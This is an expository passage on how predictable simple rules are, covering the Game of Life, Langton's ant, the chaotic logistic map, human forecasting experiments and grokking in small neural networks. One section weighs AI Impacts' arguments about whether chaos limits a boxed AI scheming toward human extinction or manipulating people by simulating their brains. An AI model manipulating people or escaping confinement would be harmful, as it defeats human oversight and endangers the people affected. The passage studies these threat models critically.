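| 12 | Two beehives |

Still, most very small patterns have simple outcomes. *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, Wolfram's 2025 study of Life, counts 102 different patterns that fit in a three-by-three square of cells. Of these, 79 end in a state that never changes and 17 in one that repeats every two steps. Predicting that a pattern will end in one of these two ways would therefore be right for 96 of the 102 and wrong for six, including the R-pentomino.

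Life is also unusual because Conway chose its rule for being hard to predict. He experimented for a long time to find a rule under which no pattern could easily be proved to grow without limit, some patterns nevertheless seemed to, and some simple patterns changed for a long time before settling. Life is therefore poor evidence of how short rules behave in general, since engineers, for example, select rules for foreseeable behaviour.

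### The glider gun

Conway conjectured that the number of live cells in a finite pattern cannot grow without limit. He offered $50 to the first person to prove or disprove this before the end of 1970.

A group of six at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including Bill Gosper, won the prize in November. Gosper sent Gardner a telegram with the coordinates of a small starting pattern. Gardner could not check it himself, so he asked Robert Wainwright, a reader with access to an IBM mainframe at work, to do it. In *Conway's Game of Life*, Wainwright (2010) recalls running the pattern for several dozen steps around mid-November and confirming Gosper's claim.

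The pattern grows into a gun, which returns to the same shape every 30 steps and sends out a glider each time. The first glider leaves at step 40. The gliders never collide because they all travel in the same direction at the same speed. Each adds five live cells, so the population passes a million after about six million steps and keeps growing. This refuted Conway's conjecture that no finite pattern could grow without limit.

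Wainwright's short run was enough to establish what the gun would do forever, because after 30 steps the gun returns to exactly the same state, with one more glider moving away for good. Since the rule is deterministic, every later cycle of 30 steps must go the same way. A billion steps of Rule 30's centre column have settled much less about its future, because no repetition has appeared.

Life Lexicon's *Infinite growth* reports that Conway later said he had always expected someone to disprove his conjecture. The record from 1970 partly supports him. He had wanted patterns that seemed to grow without limit, and Gardner's column named two kinds of pattern that would refute the conjecture: a gun, and a moving pattern that leaves a trail. Conway therefore had a good idea of what a counterexample would look like, but he could not tell from his own rule whether one existed. The episode is better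 evidence of that inability than of the usual account, in which he confidently misjudged what his rule could do.

The glider gun was designed from a shape found by observing the R-pentomino. The shape, which players named the queen bee, appears at step 785, 325 steps beyond the point Conway had reached in October. Wolfram describes it moving in an orderly way for a while and then breaking up. With two blocks beside it, it shuttles back and forth forever, and two queen bees that collide produce a glider.

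### Why no method predicts every pattern

Life, like Rule 110, is universal. Gosper and Conway showed independently that streams of gliders can carry the signals of a computer. Gardner describes Conway's example of what this means for prediction. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Someone with enough patience could build a Life pattern that tries one set of numbers after another and vanishes if it finds a solution. Anyone who could predict whether the pattern will vanish would also know whether the theorem is true.

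The same approach works for any computer program, because a builder can translate it into a Life pattern that dies out if and only if the program stops. No single method can determine whether any given program will stop, so none can determine whether any given Life pattern will die out, which makes the question undecidable.

Gardner goes further and concludes that there is no way to know in advance whether any given pattern will keep changing. His own example shows that this is too strong. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994, as Gardner noted in a postscript, so we know that the Fermat pattern would run for ever, although nobody has run it.

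Undecidability also requires unlimited space. A finite board has only finitely many patterns, so, as *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) points out, a computer can determine a pattern's fate by running it until it dies out or repeats. This could take a very long time, since even an eight-by-eight board has $2^{64}$ possible patterns. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether one pattern ever leads to another. The problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

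Working backwards can be even harder. The next step of a Life pattern is easy to calculate, but several different patterns may lead to the same one, and some patterns have no predecessor at all. Salo and Törmä (2023) prove in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* that no program can always decide whether a pattern that repeats endlessly across the plane has a predecessor. In 1972 Conway offered another $50 for a pattern with a "father" but no "grandfather", meaning one that could arise after one step but not after two. Salo and Törmä proved in 2022 that such patterns exist, and that for any number of steps, some pattern can arise after that many but not after one more.

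Many forecasts are still easy. A pattern that stays still, repeats or moves steadily through empty space is predictable for ever. A symmetrical pattern never loses its symmetry. No influence travels faster than one cell per step, so a cell 1,000 cells from the nearest live one will still be dead after 999 steps. Hashlife, which Gosper announced in 1983, is a partial shortcut. It stores the future it works out for each block of cells and reuses the result whenever the same block reappears. It can skip enormous numbers of steps on orderly patterns but saves little on disorderly ones.

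### Machines that people can predict

Gardner reports that Life impressed Gosper mainly because the outcome of such simple rules was impossible to predict. Yet Gosper and other enthusiasts later built large patterns whose behaviour they could predict in detail.

Builders can use gliders to make a NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A gun emits one glider every 30 steps. A second stream carries the message, with a glider for each 1 and a gap for each 0. The two streams cross at right angles, timed so that gliders that meet destroy each other completely. Each glider in the message removes one of the gun's gliders and each gap lets one through, so the stream that comes out is the opposite of the message. With similar gates and a memory, builders can make a computer.

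The builder can foresee the result because she has tested each part separately and knows the parts will meet only where she wants them to. She leaves enough empty space between them and can calculate when any two could first affect each other. She must time them just as carefully. One early device for turning gliders round repeats every 15 steps and works only if the glider arrives at the right moment. The gun's period of 30 is a multiple of 15, so the device is in the same state each time a glider arrives. In 2013 enthusiasts completed a reflector that stays unchanged between gliders and works whenever one arrives.

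By the 1990s people had built a Game of Life pattern that computes the prime numbers. Wolfram explains that it sends out a small spaceship (a moving pattern like the glider) at step $100 + 120n$ only if $n$ is prime, because streams of gliders destroy the spaceships at all other values of $n$. A forecaster can therefore find out whether a spaceship will leave at step 120,000,460 without running 120 million steps. She works out that $n$ is 1,000,003 and tries dividing it by the 168 primes below 1,000. None of them divides it, so the spaceship will leave. To use this shortcut, she needs to know what the pattern is for and to trust that its builders made no mistake.

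In 2023 enthusiasts built a Game of Life pattern, 116 cells by 86, and proved that it would eventually die out, though only after at least $17\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ steps. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. The number is a tower of powers, $17^{17^{17^{\cdots}}}$, whose height is itself the value of a tower of 17 seventeens. No computer could run the pattern to its end, but its builders could predict the outcome because they had designed each stage.

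These machines are strong evidence against Akman's inference. A large Life pattern is like a long piece of software, because the starting pattern serves as the program. In about 2014, builders completed a spaceship whose starting pattern fits in a rectangle of 934,852 by 290,482 cells. They could say exactly how it would move, at 31 cells every 240 steps. Yet Conway could not say how the R-pentomino would end, although it fits into a three-by-three square.

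This predictability depends on keeping stray objects out. Wainwright filled the plane with a regular array of blocks and added one extra live cell. In one position, the cell disappeared and the array recovered in two steps. In another, it started a collapse that spread in all directions, probably for ever. A builder who has tested every part of a machine may still mispredict its behaviour if a single unexpected glider reaches it.

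### Design and search

Life builders design some of the patterns they use and find others by computer search. Wolfram studied an online catalogue of Life patterns that enthusiasts thought worth naming. He distinguishes construction, in which a person plans how parts will fit together, from search, in which a computer tries many patterns and keeps those that do what the person wants. When he analysed the descriptions of recently recorded patterns, he found that search had become the more common method. The catalogue is skewed, however, because a few people recorded many variants of the same idea.

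Search and construction succeed at different tasks. Enthusiasts discovered four kinds of spaceship in 1970. Apart from two variants of these, they found no more until 1989, when somebody invented a systematic way to search for them. Enthusiasts also wanted oscillators, patterns that repeat without moving, of every possible period. In 1996 they worked out how to make one for any sufficiently long period by sending a signal round a loop of the right length. Some short periods were harder because the loop would not fit, and the first oscillator with period 19 appeared only in 2023.

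Deliberate design has also produced patterns that last far longer before dying out than those found by random search. A search through nearly $10^{16}$ random patterns, each 16 cells by 16, found none that died out after more than 1,413 steps. In 2022 somebody designed a 32-by-32 pattern that dies out after 30,274 steps.

Wolfram also measured how much patterns divide into separate parts. At each step he grouped live cells close enough to affect the same neighbour, then averaged the number of groups over a full cycle. Designed patterns usually had several parts that rarely interacted. Patterns found by search were often smaller, and many had no separate parts. He finds them hard to understand because only the whole calculation explains how they work.

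However, a pattern that is hard to understand can still be easy to predict. Anyone who has watched an oscillator go through one full cycle can predict it without an explanation of how it works. The parts that builders use most are also not typical of Life. By Wolfram's count, the most widely used is the eater, a stable seven-cell shape that can absorb a glider and then repair itself. It rarely arises from a random start. Most of the popular parts date from the game's first years.

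Builders have even found uses for the R-pentomino. When they put two between four eaters, the pattern still looks disorderly, but the eaters contain it and the whole arrangement repeats every 129 steps. Wolfram calls such an arrangement a cage, and compares it to the problem of using AI's computing power while keeping AI in line with human aims. The comparison is loose, because the builder of a Life pattern knows it will never break out once it has repeated, whereas nobody has an equally complete test for an AI system.

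### Langton's ant

The American computer scientist Christopher Langton introduced his ant in 1986. It stands on one cell of an endless grid of white and black cells and faces in one of four directions. It turns right on a white cell and left on a black one, then flips the cell's colour and moves forward one cell.

The ant starts on a white grid and turns right four times, which brings it back to its starting cell and leaves a two-by-two square of black cells. Its starting cell is now black, so it turns left, changes the cell back to white and walks away from the square. Its trail is fairly symmetrical for about 500 steps. Then it wanders for thousands of steps and leaves an irregular patch of black and white cells.

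After about 10,000 steps, the ant suddenly starts repeating the same turns every 104 steps. Each repetition moves it two cells horizontally and two vertically, so it builds a diagonal strip called the highway. From then on, predicting its position takes only arithmetic. After a million steps, it will be about 19,000 cells from the blot both horizontally and vertically.

Somebody who had watched the first 9,000 steps would reasonably but wrongly have expected more disorder. The ant reaches the highway when it creates a particular arrangement of colours around itself. From that arrangement, 104 steps lead to the same arrangement two cells further on, and the cycle repeats forever if all the cells ahead are white. The earlier steps give no obvious sign of how soon the ant will reach the highway. If one cell near the ant starts black, the wait can be anything from about 1,000 to 100,000 steps,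 depending mostly on where that cell is.

In Life, observers have been misled in the other direction, by a repetition that didn't last. In 1971 somebody found a pattern in which one part reappeared, a little further on, every 48 steps. It did so 24 times and then stopped, because the debris it had left behind caught up with it and destroyed it. The pattern settled down only after 3,911 steps. A repetition is certain to continue only if it includes everything that could later interfere with it, as the repetitions of the glider gun and the ant's highway do.

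#### What is proved about the ant

Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy published a proof in 1992 that the ant eventually leaves any limited area, whatever colours the cells have at the start. *Ants on the highway* (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024) gives a short version of the proof.

The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. If we imagine the cells coloured like a chessboard, the ant always enters cells of one colour horizontally and cells of the other vertically. If it stayed in a limited area forever, there would be only finitely many possible situations, so one of them would have to recur. Because the ant's steps can also be run backwards, its whole path would then be a loop, and it would visit each cell on that loop again and again.

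The cells above and to the right of this area's top right corner cell are outside the area. If the ant enters the corner cell horizontally, it must come from the left. It then has to leave vertically, and to stay inside it must turn right and go down. But its visit changes the cell's colour, so on the next visit it turns left and goes up, out of the area. If it enters from below instead, the same argument works with left and right turns exchanged. The supposed loop is therefore impossible.

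*How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) gives upper limits on how many steps the ant can take to leave a given area. In an area of two rows and ten columns, it can take at most 54 steps. For a nine-by-nine square, Etse's general formula gives a maximum of $10!$, or 3,628,800 steps. The results do not predict where the ant will go.

#### What is still open

Nobody has proved the conjecture that the ant always ends up on a highway if the starting pattern has finitely many black cells. Gajardo and colleagues tested it on at least 100 million random 11-by-11 starting patterns, and the ant reached the highway within 100,000 steps every time.

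They doubt that this settles the matter, because of how relatives of the ant with more colours behaved. One of these, LLRL, has four colours. It turns left on the first, second and fourth and right on the third, and each visit changes a cell to the next colour. It reached a highway in only 23% of their runs. All but about three in a million of those runs reached the same highway, and the rest reached one of four others. A smaller test would have suggested that only one existed. From a blank grid, LLRL needs 256,100 steps to reach its highway, so anyone who stopped at 100,000 would have missed it. A similar ant with six colours has not produced a highway after ten billion steps.

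The corresponding conjecture is false for some of these relatives. *Sideways on the highways* (Lutfalla, 2025) describes another six-colour ant that builds a highway from some finite starting patterns but endlessly circles a growing rectangle from others. The conjecture about Langton's ant, which has behaved more simply than most of its relatives, could still be true, but this result shows that a rule of the same type can have more than one long-run behaviour. The evidence for the highway is a long record of past runs, and the ant's own behaviour shows how such a record can mislead.

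In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles showed how to arrange coloured cells so that the ant computes the output of any logic circuit as it moves. In their NOT gate, the ant visits an input cell, whose colour determines which of two paths it takes. Only one path passes through the output cell and changes its colour. On a suitable infinite starting pattern, the ant can carry out any computation, and some questions about its path are undecidable. Nobody knows whether any are undecidable when the starting pattern is finite. If the highway conjecture is true, none are, because a computer can run the ant until the highway begins and calculate the rest of its path.

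## The logistic map and the limits of measurement

A player of the Game of Life knows the starting pattern exactly, cell by cell. An ecologist who forecasts an insect population has only an estimate of this year's numbers, and under some rules a tiny error in the estimate ruins the forecast within a few dozen steps. The standard example is the logistic map, a recursive sequence in which each term depends only on the one before:

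$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n\,(1 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the size of the population in year $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1. When insects are scarce, their number is multiplied by nearly $r$ each year. When they are plentiful, the factor $1 - x_n$ lowers the next year's number, as overcrowding would. The constant $r$ can be anything from 0 to 4, because above 4 the population can leave the scale.

Several people had independently discovered the main properties of such equations before the ecologist Robert May brought them together for a wide scientific readership in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics* (1976). He called the logistic map arguably the simplest nonlinear equation of its kind, and said similar equations could be used in genetics and to study epidemics, business cycles and the spread of rumours. He also urged that elementary mathematics courses include them, so that "students'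 intuition may be enriched". May therefore thought people could learn to expect complicated behaviour from simple rules.

Starting from 0.2, the sequence behaves very differently for three values of $r$:

| Step | $r = 2$ | $r = 3.2$ | $r = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| 1 | 0.3200 | 0.5120 | 0.6400 |
| 2 | 0.4352 | 0.7995 | 0.9216 |
| 3 | 0.4916 | 0.5129 | 0.2890 |
| 4 | 0.4999 | 0.7995 | 0.8219 |
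| 5 | 0.5000 | 0.5130 | 0.5854 |
| 6 | 0.5000 | 0.7995 | 0.9708 |
| 7 | 0.5000 | 0.5130 | 0.1133 |
| 8 | 0.5000 | 0.7995 | 0.4020 |

For any $r$ between 1 and 3, the population settles at $1 - 1/r$, which is 0.5 when $r = 2$. Just above 3 it alternates between two values. As $r$ rises further, the cycle doubles in length to 4, 8, 16 and so on. The doublings come closer together until about 3.57, where chaos begins. Some cycles beyond that point are very long. May remarked that one with 5,726 terms would look to a casual observer like a slightly noisy alternation between high and low.

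The sequence sometimes becomes easier to predict as $r$ rises. At 3.7 it is disorderly, but at 3.83 it ends up repeating three values, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. As with the 256 elementary automata, rules of the same length can produce behaviour that is easy or hard to forecast.

### Two starts that differ by $10^{-10}$

Suppose $r = 4$ and the true starting value is 0.2000000001, but a forecaster measures it as 0.2. The forecaster knows the rule perfectly and makes no arithmetic mistakes.

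| Step | Forecast, from 0.2 | Truth, from 0.2000000001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0.0000000001 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.1478 | 0.00000009 |
| 20 | 0.8200 | 0.8199 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.3203 | 0.2030 | 0.12 |
| 33 | 0.9899 | 0.3167 | 0.67 |

With an initial error of one ten-billionth, the forecast looks excellent for 20 steps but is useless by step 33. Exponential growth bias makes people underestimate Fibonacci numbers, and someone with that bias would be unlikely to expect such a small error to matter so soon.

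Each step multiplies a small error by the steepness of the curve at the current value, which for $r = 4$ is $|4 - 8x|$. This factor is 2.4 at 0.2 and 1.12 at 0.64. Between 0.375 and 0.625 it is below 1, so the error shrinks for a step. Starting from 0.2, the first eight factors multiply to about 314, a little more than $2^8 = 256$. Over a long run from a typical start, the error doubles per step on average. After 33 doublings, an error of $10^{-10}$ grows to 0.86, which is most of the range from 0 to 1.

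More precise measurement extends the forecast only slightly. With three more decimal places, the starting error is $10^{-13}$, and it takes about 43 steps to grow as large. Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore adds ten steps, because $2^{10}$ is about a thousand. Forecasting 66 steps instead of 33 requires 20 correct decimal places instead of ten.

The Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, measures this growth. It is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of the factors:

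$$\lambda = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \ln |\,r(1 - 2x_k)\,|$$

The Lyapunov exponent of the logistic map is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, at $r = 4$. At $r = 3.2$ it is about −0.92, so a measurement error shrinks to 40% of its size per step on average and eventually becomes negligible. A positive exponent in a system that stays within fixed limits is the usual sign of chaos.

The exponent also gives the prediction horizon, meaning how far ahead a forecast stays within a stated error. If the starting error is $\varepsilon$ and the forecaster can tolerate an error of $\delta$, the horizon is roughly

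$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ and $\delta = 0.1$ the formula gives 30 steps, which agrees with the table. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula with an extra constant. The error grows exponentially only on average, although Ganguly presents this rate as a minimum. The error shrinks by about a third in the step after 0.5854, and it can never exceed 1, since both sequences stay between 0 and 1.

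### An exact formula that leaves the limit in place

Anyone who knows some trigonometry can skip straight to a distant term at $r = 4$. Write the starting value as $\sin^2\theta$. The rule then gives $4\sin^2\theta\,(1 - \sin^2\theta)$, which equals $\sin^2 2\theta$, so each step simply doubles the angle:

$$x_n = \sin^2(2^n \theta), \qquad \theta = \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}$$

For a starting value of 0.2, $\theta$ is about 26.56505 degrees. Doubling it ten times gives 27,202.61 degrees. Since $\sin^2$ repeats every 180 degrees, this is equivalent to 22.61 degrees, and $\sin^2$ of that is 0.1478, as in the table.

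The formula lets us skip the intermediate steps, but it multiplies any error in the angle by $2^n$. After 33 steps, an error of a billionth of a degree has grown to 8.6 degrees. If we write the angle in binary as a fraction of 180 degrees, doubling it moves every digit one place to the left. The digit that crosses the binary point drops out because $\sin^2$ repeats every 180 degrees, so each step removes one binary digit of the starting angle. Ten decimal places give about as much precision as 33 binary digits, so after 33 steps the forecast depends on digits that nobody measured.

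There is also an exact formula at $r = 2$:

$$x_n = \frac{1 - (1 - 2x_0)^{2^n}}{2}$$

Here the power shrinks towards zero for any starting value between 0 and 1, so forecasts become more accurate the further ahead they are made for. Both versions have a shortcut, but using it to forecast further ahead requires a more precise starting measurement only at $r = 4$.

At $r = 4$, a forecaster can still predict how often values will fall in a given range. From almost every start, the share of terms below a value $x$ approaches $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}$. About 20.5% of terms lie below 0.1 and another 20.5% above 0.9, while only 6.4% lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Exceptions include a start of 0.75, which never changes. For an ordinary start, a forecaster can give the millionth term a 41% chance of lying within 0.1 of 0 or 1. This forecast is as good for the millionth term as for the hundredth,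 but it doesn't help predict whether the term will be high or low.

### Measurement and computation are separate limits

If someone sets the starting value to exactly 0.2, there is nothing to measure, and the prediction horizon disappears as long as the calculation carries enough digits. A program needs about 304 digits to find the thousandth term to three places, and about 301,000 for the millionth. Computers handle numbers of that length easily. But ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so its results stop matching the true sequence after about 50 steps, although a plot of them can look convincing long after that.

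The logistic map at $r = 4$ has a formula that gives any later value directly, but errors in measuring the starting value still limit forecasts to a short horizon. Rule 30 has the opposite difficulty, because its start is known exactly but there is no known shortcut to later states. At most other chaotic values of $r$, such as 3.9, the logistic map has both difficulties, so even a forecaster with an exact start must compute every step using many digits.

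The distinction matters when deciding how to improve a forecast. A faster computer can extend a forecast of Rule 30, but it won't help an ecologist whose insect count is wrong in the third decimal place.

### Whether people can learn a chaotic sequence

Psychologists have tested people on the logistic map, so the evidence is better than for Rule 30. Allen Neuringer and Cheryl Voss described three experiments in *Approximating Chaotic Behavior* (1993). Participants tried to produce their own sequences and, after responding, saw how far they had departed from the logistic map at $r = 4$. In the first experiment they placed a pointer along a line, and in the second they typed three-digit numbers. In the third, the researchers sometimes withheld the feedback. The responses came to look irregular, to depend strongly on small initial differences, and to follow a parabola when each was plotted against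 the previous one.

*The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* (Neuringer and Jensen, 2012) reproduces the results of one participant. The best-fitting curve through the responses was $y = -3.74x^2 + 3.69x + 0.03$, close to the true $y = -4x^2 + 4x$, and it accounted for 93% of their variation. That is impressive for someone working without the equation, but if the responses were as spread out as the map's own values, they missed the curve by about 0.1 on average. An error of that size, doubling at each step, covers the whole scale in three or four steps, so even this participant could not have forecast far ahead.

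The critics disputed what the participants had learned. Metzger (1994), in *Have subjects been shown to generate chaotic numbers?*, argued that the sequence of numbers would have to reproduce some of the central properties of chaos. *On Chaotic Behavior*, another reply from 1994, found the experiment interesting but the logistic equation an unconvincing model of the behaviour. A participant could produce the parabola by memorising pairs, such as following a value near 0.2 with about 0.64, and 0.64 with about 0.92. Someone who followed 20 such pairs exactly would start repeating within 20 responses, although ordinary human imprecision would hide the repetition.

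Neuringer and Jensen accept memory for such pairs as the reasonable explanation. In a later phase, the participants' chaotic sequences deteriorated when Neuringer and Voss imposed pauses between responses. Pauses made little or no difference when the same people had learned to respond at random. This suggests that each chaotic response depended on remembering the last one. It does not show whether people remembered a list of pairs or a general shape, such as "middling values lead to high ones, and values at either end lead to low ones", because using either requires remembering the last response.

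*The effects of goals on forecasting error in chaotic situations* (Lau, 1998) describes a different kind of task, in which people had to control the sequence. In this 1990 experiment, Nigel Harvey had participants play psychiatrists who prescribed drugs to bring a patient's monthly count of happy experiences to between 29 and 31. The logistic map generated the patients' moods, with eight values of $r$ from 2.0 to 3.9. Participants grasped the pattern in some cases and did worse in the chaotic ones.

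Lau adapted this task to test whether people's goals affect what they learn. Participants who had to treat the patients tended to remember particular instances, while those who had to find the pattern of the illness tended to learn rules. Geddes and Stevenson had used predictions to distinguish these two kinds of learning in an earlier study with a simpler system. People with a specific target could predict the next response only for sequences they had already seen, while people who had looked for the rule could also do so for new sequences. A good score on familiar values is therefore weak evidence that somebody understands the rule.

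By the late 1990s a small literature, including Michael Smithson's *Judgment under Chaos* (1997), suggested that people predict chaotic sequences better than chance. Part of that success could have come from simple correlations, such as warm days tending to follow warm days. Richard Heath therefore gave one group temperatures from the Hénon map, a chaotic rule in which each term depends on the previous two. Another group saw a series with the same correlations but no chaotic rule. On each of 120 trials, participants saw eight days of temperatures and forecast the next four.

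Accuracy fell from the first forecast day to the fourth for the chaotic series, as expected if people were using something about the rule. For the artificial series, it stayed constant and high. Heath concluded that people are sensitive to chaos itself. His comparison is evidence against the idea that they used only ordinary correlations, but a person who had learned a few local patterns, such as "a very hot day is followed by a cold one", would also predict later days less accurately.

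Innovations Report's *Professor makes sense of chaos* reported the study as showing that one person in four may have a special gift for predicting uncertainties like the weather. It misleadingly described the comparison series as random and therefore unpredictable, although participants forecast that series well. Sensitivity to a rule over four days also would not let anyone forecast beyond the prediction horizon.

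In a 2020 experiment, Guastello, Futch and colleagues asked 147 untrained undergraduates to forecast series from four chaotic systems, one to four steps ahead. Results differed widely between people, and also varied with the system and the number of steps ahead. The weaker forecasters relied on moving averages, while the best matched the actual numbers more closely. A moving average would be useless on the logistic map at $r = 4$, because the long-run correlation between successive terms is zero even though each term determines the next.

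These experiments support a more favourable view of common sense than Akman's. People can learn useful regularities in a chaotic sequence from feedback, some much better than others. But no experiment has shown a person forecasting such a sequence far ahead, and no amount of talent would make that possible with imprecise starting values.

### What chaos means for claims about advanced AI

The horizon limits AI systems as well as people if intelligence cannot remove it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, examines which claims about advanced AI this affects. They first criticise a story in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in human extinction. To plan such a chain, the AI would have to foresee the exact outcome of many chaotic processes.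 Heninger and Johnson call the idea ridiculous, though they found no written example of it and admit that few people's worries depend on it.

The same reasoning has been applied to how far an AI could surpass people. Almost anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, machines have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no player can plan beyond a few bounces, because the ball's motion is chaotic. A superhuman player would therefore need faster reactions or shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table. Where a task depends on long-range prediction of a chaotic system, extra intelligence soon stops helping. An AI that measured the starting value of a logistic sequence at $r = 4$ a million times more precisely than a human rival could predict only about 20 steps further.

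Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that humans aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligent AI, since intelligence matters less for long-term goals. AI Impacts thinks that unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

Neurons and networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with a Lyapunov time (the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7) that is typically under a second. In the most ambitious part of their analysis, Heninger and Johnson infer that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second. If so, an AI could not manipulate people by simulating them and trying out different messages.

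The one-second figure does not follow from the Lyapunov time alone. For the logistic map at $r = 4$, the Lyapunov time is 1.44 steps, yet the forecast from ten correct decimal places lasted about 33 steps, 23 times as long. A sufficiently precise copy of a brain might likewise stay accurate for many Lyapunov times, though each further one would require a copy 2.7 times as precise. The evidence about whole brains is also thin because, as AI Impacts acknowledges, researchers can rarely tell chaos from noise in recordings of their electrical activity. Someone who wants to persuade people may, like an advertiser, need to know only which message works more often, and chaos need not prevent that kind of statistical forecast.

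Ganguly goes beyond limits on forecasting and argues that an AI system cannot always work out how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. He only sketches a proof, and his claim is that no single method works in every environment. The calculation may still be easy in a particular environment, as it is for the logistic map at $r = 4$.

Chaos is a much weaker obstacle to an AI that can watch what happens and adjust. Heninger and Johnson note that anyone trying to control the weather would have to change their actions daily as the uncertainties grew. In the logistic map at $r = 4$, a population of exactly 0.75 stays there, but any small deviation doubles at each step. A controller who can measure the population to within 0.001 can forecast only about ten steps. If the controller can also add or remove a few insects after each measurement, they can keep the population within about 0.002 of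 0.75 indefinitely. An onlooker who knows the controller's aim can then predict the population at step 1,000 to two decimal places, though not the individual corrections.

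## A small neural network that learns to add

Somebody wrote down the rule that produces the behaviour of each system so far, but nobody writes down how a neural network will do its task. Engineers write a short procedure for adjusting the network, and the network's own method emerges after thousands of repetitions. *Grown, Not Crafted*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on advanced AI, describes such systems as "grown" and raises the question of how so simple a procedure can yield complex AIs. Researchers can answer much of that question for one kind of tiny network that learns to add.

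A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, known as weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The neurons form layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. The loss, $L$, is a single number that measures how wrong the answers are on a set of training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce it:

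$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps. The gradient, $\nabla L$, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has one weight, multiplies its input by that weight, and should output 6 when the input is 2. If the loss is the squared error, $(2w-6)^2$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 2.4, then 2.88, then 2.976. Each step removes four fifths of the remaining error, so the weight after $n$ steps is $3(1 - 0.2^n)$, and a forecaster can calculate it without working through the earlier steps. Nobody has such a formula for a typical network with hundreds of thousands of weights, where the best change to each weight depends on all the others.

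Training, like a cellular automaton, applies one short rule to its own result thousands of times. But the loss depends on every training example, and training produces a second, much longer rule, which is the trained network that turns questions into answers. Rule 30 fits into eight bits, while one of the adding networks has more than 220,000 weights. The starting weights and the choice of examples are random. Once these are fixed, the basic update is deterministic, and anyone can find out what training will produce by running it.

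### Memorising first and generalising later

Addition modulo 97 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The full table has 9,409 entries. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of such tables and tested them on the rest. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Each number was a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn the table's structure only from the entries in its training set.

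In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained the network on half the table for division modulo 97. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, and dividing powers subtracts their exponents, so dividing these numbers is the same problem as subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The network answered the training examples almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of answering unseen examples correctly until step 100,000, and came close to perfect on them only near step one million. Power and colleagues named this late improvement "grokking". They found it typical of all the operations they studied, including addition, when the training set was barely large enough.

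Practitioners would normally have stopped training early, because the loss on unseen examples rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, which usually means that further training is doing harm. They would have had good reason to expect the loss to keep rising, just as someone who watches Langton's ant for 9,000 steps has good reason to expect its path to stay irregular.

On the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. In another task, which combined rearrangements of five objects, the networks trained on 25 to 30% of the table. In that range, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

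### Addition by rotation

A year later, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed how one such network adds. The network, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples, with one update per epoch.

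They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Their settings removed a thousandth of each weight per step, so a weight that the training examples did not otherwise change would halve in about 690 steps.

The network's method treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. For a chosen whole number $k$, known as the frequency, the number $a$ corresponds to an angle of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, or $360k/113$ degrees. The calculation has four steps:

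1. The network converts $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. It combines them to get the cosine and sine of the total angle. If $\alpha$ is the angle for $a$ and $\beta$ the angle for $b$, the cosine of the total is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and the sine is $\sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.
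4. It adds up these scores for several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

For example, 50 + 80 is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, 50 corresponds to an angle of 70.1 degrees and 80 to 328.1 degrees. The angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17.

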